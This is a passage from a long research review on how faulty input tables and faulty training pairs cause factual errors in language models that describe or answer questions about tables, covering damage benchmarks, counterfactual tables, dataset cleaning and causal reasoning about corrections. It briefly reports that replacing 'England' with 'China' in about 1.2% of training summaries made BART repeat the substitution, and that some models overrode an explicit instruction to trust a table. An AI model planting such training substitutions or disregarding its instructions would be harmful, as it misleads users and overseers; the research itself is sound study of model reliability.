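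The results are easier to reconcile with the basketball study if its two steps are considered separately. The later studies compare formats that already put each value in its own labelled field, so they correspond to the step from rows to JSON. They did not test a change from anything like the raw log, the step that brought the largest improvement in the basketball study. None of them compares layouts for 450-word reports on hundreds of events, so JSON's advantage over rows may persist for that task. For a new model, it makes sense to separate the values and complete the names first, and then test a few formats on the actual task.

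Rearranging a table changes many more of a newer model's individual answers than its overall accuracy suggests, as it did for Llama 2 in *FREB-TQA*. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna, on tasks that included assigning table rows to categories. They rewrote the tables in other formats and orders, and confirmed that no content had been lost by reconstructing the original from each new version. As a control, they also sent identical requests twice. Changing only the format altered 12% to 21% of each model's classifications, which for the open models was about ten times as many as repeating the request did. Between 32% and 43% of classifications changed under at least one rewrite of the table, but the overall score moved by less than one point for some models and by no more than seven for any.

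If long summaries behave similarly, then one false sentence disappearing when the layout changes is weak evidence that the old layout caused it. A drop of two-thirds across 30 games is much stronger evidence, because answers that switch back and forth would largely cancel out.

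## The reverse test: damaging clean tables on purpose

A damage test starts with a table that has no known faults, whereas a correction test starts with a model error and a guess about which fault in the input caused it. Researchers check that the model handles the clean table correctly, introduce one fault of their choosing and count the errors that follow.

Starting with a clean table and then damaging it removes some of the uncertainty in the election study. The researchers know what the fault is because they introduced it, so they don't have to work out whether a crowded cell or a missing party led to a wrong verb. A program can introduce the same fault into hundreds of tables, whereas the Aberdeen team repaired each table by hand. If the model has already answered correctly from the clean table, it is unlikely to fail on the damaged one because it generally can't do the task.

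### The RADAR benchmark

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, applied this method to questions about tables. Twelve data scientists collected public tables on subjects such as taxi rides, nurses' pay and Olympic medals, cleaned them and wrote questions about them. The result was 53 tasks based on 27 tables. A team of experts then wrote 260 small programs, each of which introduces one of five faults into a table:

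| Fault | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Empties a cell | A taxi ride with no distance |
| Bad values | Inserts an obvious error or placeholder | A fare of −1.00 |
| Outliers | Inserts an implausible extreme | A $10,000 fare for a short ride |
| Inconsistent formatting | Writes the same kind of value in different styles | "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" |
| Inconsistent logic | Makes cells contradict each other | A ride that ends before it starts |

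Each program damages at least one row and at most 10% of the rows. Gu and colleagues produced the tables in four lengths and three widths, which gave 2,980 combinations of a table and a question, including the clean versions.

They call the clean table T and the damaged one Tₚ. A third version, the recovered table Tᵣ, is what remains after a careful analyst has repaired the damage or removed the rows that cannot be repaired. If Q is the question and f is the calculation it calls for, the correct answer is

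A = f(Q, Tᵣ)

The model receives only Q and Tₚ. The programs damage the table so that f(Q, Tₚ), the result of calculating without noticing the fault, is wrong or impossible to compute.

A small table of taxi rides, adapted from the paper, shows why the correct answer comes from Tᵣ and not from T. The question asks for the average fare per mile:

| Ride | Distance (miles) | Fare | Fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
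| R001 | 5.3 | $18.50 | $3.49 |
| R002 | 8.2 | $25.00 | $3.05 |
| R003 | 7.0 | $28.75 | $4.11 |

The mean of the three rates is $3.55. Suppose a program changes the last fare to −1.00. If the error goes unnoticed, that ride's rate becomes −$0.14 and the mean falls to $2.13. A fare cannot be negative, and the passenger's actual fare can't be worked out from the rest of the table, so it makes sense to drop the ride. The mean of the other two rates is $3.27.

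The right answer for the damaged table is therefore $3.27, although the right answer for the original was $3.55. Researchers who kept the original answer as their standard would mark a model wrong for reading the damaged table correctly. A model that answered $3.55 would be suspect, because it must have got the lost fare from somewhere other than the table. The two answers are the same only when the damage can be undone, as when a model reads "$18.50" as 18.50 or calculates a missing body mass index from height and weight.

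Likewise, if researchers delete a candidate's vote share from the table, the model's written description should leave it out.

### How far accuracy fell

Gu and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In one, it had to reason in text alone, and in the other it could write and run Python code. In both, the prompt described all five faults and told the model to repair what it could and discard the rest. These are the percentages of correct answers with code, on tables of about 8,000 tokens:

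| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly from the clean tables but only about half when data were missing. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 59%, is o4-mini's worst result, on contradictory entries. Its average accuracy across the five faults was about 62%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made more mistakes on clean tables but did much better when data were missing.

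Discarding a bad row was usually easier than recovering a value. With code, o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time when the solution was to drop rows and 44.8% when it had to derive a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

One reason is that a standard line of code can drop every row with an empty cell, whether or not the model has understood the problem. If ride R002 had no distance, for instance, this code would give the correct mean of $3.80. Gu and colleagues saw models succeed this way, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model noticed the fault.

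A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to handle the fault, either. In one case, o4-mini had to find the average number of registered nurses employed in states with higher wages, using a table with missing data. Its code handled the missing data and returned the correct figure, 52,786, but the model then recalculated the average in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738.

### Why the clean result matters

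The effects of damage are hard to measure in a model that already fails on clean tables. Without code, Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly answered only one of 53 questions (1.9%) on the clean tables and between 0% and 3.8% on the damaged ones. GPT-4.1 without code scored 17.0% on clean tables and 28.3% on tables with inconsistent formatting. Messy formatting is unlikely to have helped, so the increase is probably due to chance.

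Gu and colleagues therefore also compared results on only the questions a model had answered correctly from the clean table. Contradictory entries lowered every model's accuracy in this comparison, and the other faults also caused widespread declines.

The election study reran only sentences that contained errors, so its results could only improve. Testing only answers that were originally correct creates the opposite problem, because the results can only get worse. In *FREB-TQA*, for example, a harmless rearrangement of rows spoiled about 16% of the answers that Llama 2 had originally got right. A damage test therefore needs a control edit, such as shuffling the rows, and only failures beyond those caused by the control are evidence that the inserted fault caused harm. Contradictory entries spoiled 59% of o4-mini's correct answers, far more than 16%, although the comparison is loose because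 the models and questions differ.

Table size can also obscure the effect of damage. On a subset of ten tasks, accuracy without code fell as tables grew and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. Tables with more columns and fewer rows were easier than others with the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues noticed that models tended to work through a table row by row, so each extra row gave them another chance to make a mistake. Size made little difference when models used code. A damage test on long tables without code may therefore mostly measure how well a model keeps track of many rows, which was also a difficulty with the longest election tables.

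### Missing values, duplicates and shuffled columns

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested smaller models with simpler damage. They removed one cell needed for the answer, repeated some rows, or shuffled the columns. They also recorded how often the model mentioned the missing or duplicate data. The table gives accuracy before and after each change, in percent:

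| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mentioned the fault (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Look up a value | 50 → 47 | 29 → 43 | 57, 60 |
| Missing value | Sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 | 44, 44 |
| Missing value | Average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 | 51, 51 |
| Duplicate rows | Sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 | 27, 8 |
| Duplicate rows | Average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 | 11, 6 |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 | Not applicable |
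| Shuffled columns | Average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 | Not applicable |

The tables with missing values were twice as long as the others, which helps explain their lower starting scores.

Shuffling the columns changes no facts, so it can serve as a control edit. Llama's score on sums fell by 11 percentage points with shuffled columns and by 21 with duplicate rows. So perhaps half of the apparent effect of duplication would have come from any change to the table. For Qwen's averages, the control accounts for only 4 of the 16 points lost.

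Qwen's scores rose after the researchers removed a value. Wolff and Hulsebos suggest that the model often declined to answer lookup questions when the value was missing, and that their automatic judge counted this as correct. If so, removing the value made the questions easier for a model that readily declines.

Their rule for sums and averages may also have affected the scores. They recalculated the correct answer by, in effect, setting the missing value to 0. This makes no difference to a sum, but it changes an average if the empty row still counts. If the third taxi fare were missing, the mean of the two known fares would be $21.75, which is the right answer under RADAR's approach, while counting the missing fare as zero would give $14.50. The same answer can be marked right in one damage test and wrong in another, so researchers need to publish the rule they used for the recovered table.

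### Newer models and tables with no right answer

Unlike RADAR, where every question still has an answer after the damage, *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that become unanswerable. It uses 19 kinds of edit to create 2,340 test cases, which human experts checked. Twelve kinds leave the correct answer unchanged. The other seven destroy evidence that the question depends on, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them could run code.

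For the twelve harmless kinds of edit, Shi and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original table:

failure rate = correct answers that became wrong / all answers that were correct before the edit

The average failure rate was 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Shuffling rows or columns and replacing a header with a synonym did comparatively little harm. The most damaging edit for every model was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations, which the models failed to exclude. Some failures may be chance variation between runs, but chance does not explain why the same edit did the most damage to all eight models.

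The models did much worse when the table no longer supported any answer. Shi and colleagues gave 1 point for a justified refusal, half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and none for an answer without a valid objection. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 24.2%, and the others scored between 6% and 15%. The average across all models was 16.5% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted, as when a table gave two values for the same fact or used the same header for two different columns.

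In one of the two source datasets, 74.8% of the answers without a valid refusal contained no hint of a problem. T5-base and Llama 2 had likewise produced a result for the Minnesota referendum from unlabeled figures. Adding warnings to the prompt improved the models' scores in TrustDABench, but the scores remained low.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on RADAR's tables and found that a fault's position affects how well models detect it. They moved the damaged rows without changing their contents and asked the models to find every one that could affect the answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all of these rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 each did about 12 percentage points better when the rows were near the bottom. All three models did worse when the damaged rows were far apart. A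 damage test that always puts the fault in the same place could therefore overstate or understate the fault's effect.

The models often failed to repair damage even when the researchers had marked it, so finding the fault was only part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, each model inspected five shuffled copies of a table, and the researchers then gave it detailed guidance on handling the faults it had reported. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points across five models.

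### Tables with deliberately false values

Researchers can also replace a true value with a false but believable one, to see whether a model reads the table or recalls the fact from training. The corrected election table gave Eleanor Holmes Norton's true share of the vote, 90%, so a model that relied on memory would have written the same sentence as one that read the cell. If the table gave her 61% instead, a model that read the cell would write 61%, and one that relied on memory would write 90%.

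*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes an early version of this idea. It involved swapping values between tables, such as the lengths of the film *Bridesmaids* and the album *Breakfast in America*, and then having models judge statements against the altered tables.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, did this with a football database. They reassigned facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship, while keeping the links between tables intact. They then put 214 questions to each model in two versions, one for the true database and one for the false one. An answer counted as correct if it followed the database supplied. The table gives the percentage correct with true and then with false values:

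| Model | Lookup in one table | Lookup across tables | Several steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The two stronger models had no trouble reading a single false value from a table, but their accuracy fell when they had to combine tables or reason in several steps. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on memory as the reasoning gets harder, and in many of the changed answers they inspected, the explanation did cite real-world facts.

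This reading is plausible, but the drop in accuracy alone does not establish it. A wrong answer might match neither the database nor the real world. The researchers also chose the names in each pair of questions separately for the two databases, so a pair could concern different players or clubs. They had not yet asked the models the same questions without any tables, which would show what each model could answer from its training.

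Yang and colleagues measured recall more directly, by counting only the cases in which a model replaced a false value with the true one. They gave 57 well-known films the wrong director. In their table, for instance, Stanley Kubrick directed *Taken*, a film that Pierre Morel really made. They asked models to clean the table, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to trust the table over their own knowledge:

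| Model | Real director restored, ordinary prompt | Real director restored, told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |

It is hard to fault the models for the first column, since correcting a false credit is a reasonable way to clean a table. The second is stronger evidence that memory interfered, because the models had clear instructions not to make such corrections. As a control, the researchers replaced the films' titles with invented ones and left the false directors in place. No model then supplied the real director, so the familiar titles must have prompted the changes.

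A model that knows more can be more likely to replace a false table entry with the fact it remembers. With the ordinary prompt, the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models restored the real director for 7 of the 52 films it knew, and the largest did so for 37 of 53. Models changed false cities for hospitals and breweries much less often, in at most 14% of cases. In a test on election tables, famous contests are therefore the most likely to trigger recall, and obscure or invented ones measure reading with less interference from memory.

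### From answers to descriptions

RADAR scores short answers, so its percentages do not translate into error rates for written descriptions. To answer a question about an average, the model must use every relevant row, and a single fare of −1.00 can make the answer wrong. A description can leave that ride out, in which case annotators might record an omission but would find no factual error. But a description also contains many statements, and each can be wrong separately.

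Some of the material for a damage test on descriptions already exists. In *TABREX*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2025) altered 710 tables in 12 ways each and paired them with short summaries. The tables included 150 from ToTTo and 150 from a collection of basketball statistics. They wanted to test whether automatic quality measures detect the changes, not to see what a model writes from a damaged table.

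The 630 inputs from the election study that T5-base described without a factual error are a natural starting point. Researchers could delete the winner's vote share from some of them, delete an irrelevant cell from others as a control, and count the new errors in each group. If wrong winners and invented percentages appeared mainly in the first group, that would be direct evidence that missing cells cause the kind of error found in the Norton example.

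## Faulty training data as a separate source of error

In table-to-text generation, "bad data" can mean a faulty table given to a trained model or faulty pairs of tables and sentences used to train it. Correcting the input table does not change what the model learned in training. When Sundararajan and colleagues reran T5 on the corrected election tables, the model still had any habits it had picked up from ToTTo's training pairs.

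### How a training pair teaches a model to add facts

Fine-tuning is extra training that prepares a general model for one task. For each table, the model adjusts its parameters to make the paired reference sentence more probable. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving User Controlled Table-To-Text Generation Robustness*, express the quantity that fine-tuning minimises in roughly this form:

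L = −Σ log P(Sᵢ | S₁ … Sᵢ₋₁, T, H)

Sᵢ is the next word of the reference sentence, T is the table and H is the set of highlighted cells. The formula has no term for whether the table supports the word. If a reference sentence says that a candidate won "on November 4" and the table has no date, the model can lower L only by making that date more probable. After thousands of similar pairs, it will tend to write a date whether or not the input has one.

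ToTTo's annotators tried to prevent this by deleting unsupported phrases. Parikh and colleagues report that the deletions changed 85.3% of the Wikipedia sentences and cut their average length by about two-fifths, from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. Training on the raw sentences would therefore have given a model many examples of text that adds facts the table doesn't support.

The revision did not fix everything. Annotators often disagreed about verbs, such as whether a table of football goals supports "netted". T5 also made most of its errors in verbs, although nobody has tested for a connection. A reference sentence can also be faithful to the full table but contain a fact missing from the highlighted cells. In 2022 the Aberdeen researchers found that 5% to 6% of T5's sentences were generated from poorly selected cells. At that rate, about 6,000 to 7,200 of ToTTo's 120,761 training pairs would have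 poor selections, though some of these would have surplus cells rather than missing ones.

### Cleaning the E2E restaurant data

An early experiment on faulty pairs used E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. Each input is a short list of attributes, such as name, price range and area, and crowd workers wrote about eight descriptions per list. In up to 40% of the data, the description omits or adds information. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, kept the descriptions and rewrote the lists to match them. For example, one worker put a coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre when the list had it by the riverside, so the cleaned list has "city centre". This method doesn't establish which location is right, but it suits training because the model is meant to learn to write sentences that follow the list.

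A script of text-matching rules made the changes, imperfectly: in a manual check of 200 cleaned pairs, 39 still had a mistake. The researchers trained two systems on the original or the cleaned pairs and tested both on original and cleaned lists. They measured the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong attributes divided by the number of attributes in the input. Each cell below gives this rate, in percent, after training on the original pairs and then after training on the cleaned ones:

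| System | Original test lists | Cleaned test lists |
|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | 15.94 → 0.97 | 10.31 → 1.72 |
| TGen | 4.27 → 0.12 | 4.05 → 0.87 |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51 → 29.37 | 35.03 → 31.94 |

TGen's reranker chooses the candidate sentence that best matches the input. Cleaning the training pairs helped more than the reranker did, and using both cut errors on the original test lists by 97%. SC-LSTM hardly improved, and the researchers suspect that it could not handle this dataset however clean the training pairs were.

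Comparing results on the original and cleaned test lists does not test whether correcting the input removes a model's errors. A list that puts Cotto by the riverside is readable, and its only fault was being paired with a sentence about the city centre. The cleaned lists are also more varied and harder, so results on the two sets are not directly comparable.

Nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions. Without the reranker, the error rate was 15.94%, of which missing attributes made up 15.77 percentage points. Correcting only the training lists whose descriptions left something out lowered the rate to 2.61%, while correcting only those whose descriptions added information lowered it only to 13.09%. Additions were rare both before cleaning (0.06%) and after full cleaning (0.20%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on incomplete descriptions makes a model omit things, but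 weak evidence about invented facts. The Aberdeen scheme counts omissions separately, so most of the 97% reduction would not count as a reduction in factual errors under it.

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) provides better evidence on invented facts. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto replaced "England" with "China" in the reference summaries of 2,383 examples from a news summarisation dataset, about 1.2% of the total. After training on this data, the language model BART made the same substitution in summaries of articles it had not trained on.

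They also traced errors back to the training examples that had encouraged them, starting from 20 summaries that named people absent from the article. Removing 50,000 suspect examples and retraining lowered the rate of such hallucinations from 18.05% to 5.24%. Unlike Dušek and colleagues' systems, BART had been pretrained on a large body of general text, but this did not protect it from a small number of bad pairs.

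### Whether models repeat or amplify the errors they learn from

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, compared models with their training data directly. They used three datasets of conversations in which a speaker is supposed to draw on a passage of background text. Two linguists labelled 200 human responses from each dataset and 200 responses from each model trained on it. The table gives the percentage that were wholly or partly hallucinated:

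| Source of responses | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The human figures are so high because the definition covers anything the passage does not support, including opinions and true statements. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were personal disclosures, which are normal in conversation. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 built to stay close to the passage, did well on that dataset. However, 42% of its responses were faithful but uncooperative, and most of those copied large parts of the passage with little regard for the conversation.

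Dziri and colleagues conclude that the training data and the models both contribute to hallucination, and that most of the models amplify it. The second conclusion is less certain than the first. When crowd workers labelled a larger sample of 4,000 human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, they marked 74.4% as hallucinated. Using that figure, GPT-2's excess over its training data falls from 19 percentage points to 7, and DoHA hallucinates less than its training data.

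For the follow-up study *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers edited 21,447 Wizard of Wikipedia responses so that the source passage would support them. The share of hallucinated responses fell from 71.4% in the original dataset to 5.6% in a sample of the edited one. Human judges then found hallucinations in 55.8% of responses from a T5 model trained on the original data and 23.2% of responses from one trained on the edited data. The edited training set was about a third the size of the original, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

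Compared with the people they learned from, the T5 model trained on the original data hallucinated less often, and the one trained on edited data hallucinated about four times as often. This doesn't fit simple copying or steady amplification of errors in the training data. Much of the remaining 23.2% probably came from pretraining or from how the model handled the passage.

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has complicated the idea of clean training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites 2024 research by Gekhman and colleagues on fine-tuning examples that contain facts new to the model. Models may learn such examples slowly and then make more errors about facts they had already learned. According to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), fine-tuning on verified factual text reduced hallucinations less than fine-tuning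 on text that the model had generated and classified as factual. A true sentence can evidently be a poor training example if nothing the model has already learned supports it. Both findings concern facts recalled from memory, so they apply to tables only by analogy.

### Why perfect training data would still leave errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. They start from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in their imagined test come from the training text and half are random, plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take the test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that cannot separate true from false statements of some kind must be giving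 substantial probability to false ones, and will therefore sometimes write them. The result is a lower limit on errors:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of statements above the threshold.

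A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test and δ is 0.01, it will give a false birthday at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%, of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

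Assuming error-free text makes the argument stronger, since faulty text would presumably add errors. The argument also assumes that wrong answers far outnumber valid ones and that the model is well calibrated, which limits its reach. Standard pretraining encourages calibration, but later training can undo it, so the result applies only to base models, which have had no further training. A system that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations persist in finished products largely because benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

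Eleanor Holmes Norton's missing vote share resembles a birthday, because nothing in the other cells determines it. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a model to guess when a table is incomplete, even after training on error-free data. It gives much less reason to expect a model to misread a share that is in the input, since a model can learn to copy a cell. Kalai and colleagues attribute failures on learnable tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, to a poor model. Their inequality assumes that the model samples text according to its probabilities, but T5 searched for the most probable sentence, so the percentages do not apply to the election study.

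### Testing the training tables and the inputs together

After correction, the two T5 models each still named the wrong winner in 5 of 11 candidate lists. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that patterns learned in fine-tuning were responsible, but they did not test this by correcting the training tables. Based on the published settings, T5-base processed about 360,000 training pairs, counting repeats, and T5-large only about 36,000, yet they failed on the same number of lists. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because the models also differ in size.

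A direct test would train one copy of T5 on the original pairs and another on corrected pairs, then give both copies the original and the corrected inputs. For T5-base and the 40 harder inputs, half of the results already exist:

| Training pairs | Errors with original inputs | Errors with corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 26 |
| Corrected | Not tested | Not tested |

If the copy trained on corrected pairs made far fewer than 26 errors with corrected inputs, the faulty training tables would have partly caused the original model's errors. Suppose that copy made 44 errors with the original inputs and 10 with the corrected ones. Correcting the training pairs would then have removed 4 errors with the original inputs and 16 with the corrected ones, so it would help mainly when the inputs are corrected too.

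The new experiment should use a random sample of inputs, corrected by rules written in advance. The 40 harder inputs are all ones that T5-base got wrong, so testing on them would make a retrained model look better than it is. Retraining on the original pairs with a new random starting point would show how much the error count varies by chance. Dušek and colleagues averaged their results over five runs with different random starting points.

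The reference sentences should stay the same, and each corrected training table must still support its sentence. For example, cutting a Senate table to the two leading candidates would create a faulty pair if the reference sentence mentioned a third candidate.

The closest existing experiment on ToTTo suggests that training on tidier tables could even make a model perform worse. Hu and colleagues trained BART on the usual highlighted cells, then tested it on careless selections, with surplus cells or headers added or irrelevant cells removed. Its BLEU score fell from 48.6 to 43.9. When they included careless selections in the training data, the scores rose to 49.1 on clean inputs and 48.2 on careless ones. None of their changes removed a cell that the reference sentence needed, so the model could learn to ignore surplus cells without learning to invent facts. A copy of T5 trained only on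 corrected tables might likewise do worse on the original inputs, so the test should include both original and corrected inputs.

Correcting the training tables might also leave a misleading pattern in place. Wikipedia pages about politicians probably describe more victories than defeats, and a model could learn from entirely accurate pairs that the person in the title usually wins. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that removing faulty examples may not help with such patterns. A third copy of T5, trained on equal numbers of winners and losers, would test for this one. If that copy stopped calling Chuck DeVore and Joseph Haslet winners but the copy trained on corrected tables still did so, the cause would be the mix of examples and not their accuracy.

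Training would take little compute. In the original study, T5-base took about seven days on one consumer graphics card, and T5-large took two days on a faster one. Most of the work would be correcting the political tables in the training set and marking the new sentences.

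## What a vanished error shows about its cause

Sundararajan and colleagues describe faults in the election inputs as "responsible for many output errors". Their evidence is that many errors disappeared when they corrected the inputs. Inferring responsibility from that observation requires several assumptions.

### The inference, premise by premise

For one error in one text, the argument has five premises:

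1. The model made the error when it received the original input.
2. It did not make the error when it received the corrected input.
3. The two inputs differed only in the suspected fault.
4. The model, the prompt, the settings and the annotator's standard stayed the same.
5. Chance does not explain the difference between the two texts.

If all five conditions hold, the model would not have made this error without the fault in the table. Lawyers call this but-for causation, and it is enough reason to repair the table.

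Careful marking can establish the first two premises. The third is harder to satisfy, because correcting a fault nearly always changes something else too. Adding Norton's party and vote share filled a gap, but it also lengthened the string and probably separated her name from the word "Republican", which had directly followed it. Either change might have affected what Llama 2 wrote. The fourth premise fails when the researchers changed the prompt along with the table.

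Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to one model and one prompt. It also does not show that the fault was sufficient to produce the error. Llama 2 13B made no factual error on nine of the harder election inputs that had misled T5-base, so the faults in those nine were not enough to mislead every model. An error that remains after the correction does not rule out the suspected fault as a cause, because a second fault can also produce the error.

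### Two views of responsibility

Whether the model was to blame is a separate question. One view is that the input was responsible, because the four cells that Llama 2 received did not include Norton's 90%. On this view, it is unfair to blame the model for lacking data it was not given. Whoever prepares the data can add the missing cell once, and every model that later uses the table will benefit.

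The opposing view is that incomplete data are normal and a competent writer copes with them. The four cells supported a dull but accurate sentence naming Norton and Simonds as candidates. Llama 2 instead gave the winner a smaller share of the vote than the loser. The missing cells explain why the model did not have the right figure, but not why it supplied a wrong one or wrote a sentence that contradicts itself.

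The model could also have stated that the figure was missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer. When a request is underspecified, it accepts a response that asks for clarification or offers several possibilities, but not a single answer with no disclaimer, so the Norton sentence would fail.

Each view is useful for a different decision. Someone who can't change the model but has a budget for cleaning data needs to know which repairs prevent errors. When choosing a model for data that nobody will check, one needs to know how the model handles gaps in the data, and a correction test can't show this because it removes the gap. An error that disappears after a correction is a reason to repair the input, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the model.

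### The form of the answer as a further cause

The instructions can contribute too. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social-media post that had 12,400 likes and 870 replies but included no text from the replies. The models had to describe the public reaction, which nobody could know from that input. Usman kept the input and the question the same and changed only the form of the answer. The table gives the percentage of trials in which five of the models invented a reaction:

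| Model | Free text | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form. GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in free text, but always invented one when the form required it.

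A second set of inputs consisted of customer-support tickets for calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented nothing about the customer in 20 free-text trials, but when a form required it to choose the customer's mood from a list, it invented one in all 20 trials. When Usman supplied the transcript, the model filled in the same form correctly every time.

In this case, either adding the transcript or removing the required field would make the error vanish. A researcher who tested only the first correction could blame the missing data, while one who tested only the second could blame the form. Both would have found a but-for cause. When causes work jointly, the shares of the error that each one explains can add up to more than 100%.

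The same reasoning applies to the election results. T5-base made 62% fewer errors after correction, but a better model might have avoided many of those errors with the original tables, so we can't attribute 62% of the errors to the input and 38% to the model. The instructions probably did less to make the models supply a value than a required field would. One common prompt asked Llama 2 for "a single coherent sentence", so it could omit a vote share.

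### Whether the input could support the statement

Research on systems that look up documents before answering offers a way to separate errors that better reading could have prevented from errors where the model should have declined to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the supplied text sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" error code its name. A passage that mentions Room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains why web pages go missing is relevant but insufficient.

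Joren and colleagues allow a passage to count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because they want to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. By this definition, the corrected Minnesota table was sufficient for a statement about the No vote, although its figure probably included blank ballots.

They labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand and recorded whether each model answered correctly, declined or gave a wrong answer. The results, in percent, are for models from 2024:

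| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

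Claude was wrong far more often when the passage was insufficient. GPT-4o was wrong only slightly more often, because it usually declined or found the answer some other way. This suggests that the harm from missing information depends on the model, though it is not a correction test, because the questions with sufficient passages were different from those with insufficient ones.

Partial information may lead a model to make more errors than no information. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no supporting text and 66.1% when the text was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions whose text was insufficient, and these may be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without supporting text and 52% with it. A model may also guess when a table gives one of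 two vote shares but not when it gives neither, although nobody has tested this on the election data.

A description has no single question to answer, so researchers would have to judge sufficiency separately for each disputed statement. For some of the election inputs, the judgements would be:

| Input | Disputed point | Sufficient? | What a careful writer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton, original | Her vote share | No | Leave it out |
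| Alaska, original | The two leading shares | Yes | Report 48.0% and 45.8% |
| Minnesota, original | Which option won | No | Leave out the outcome |
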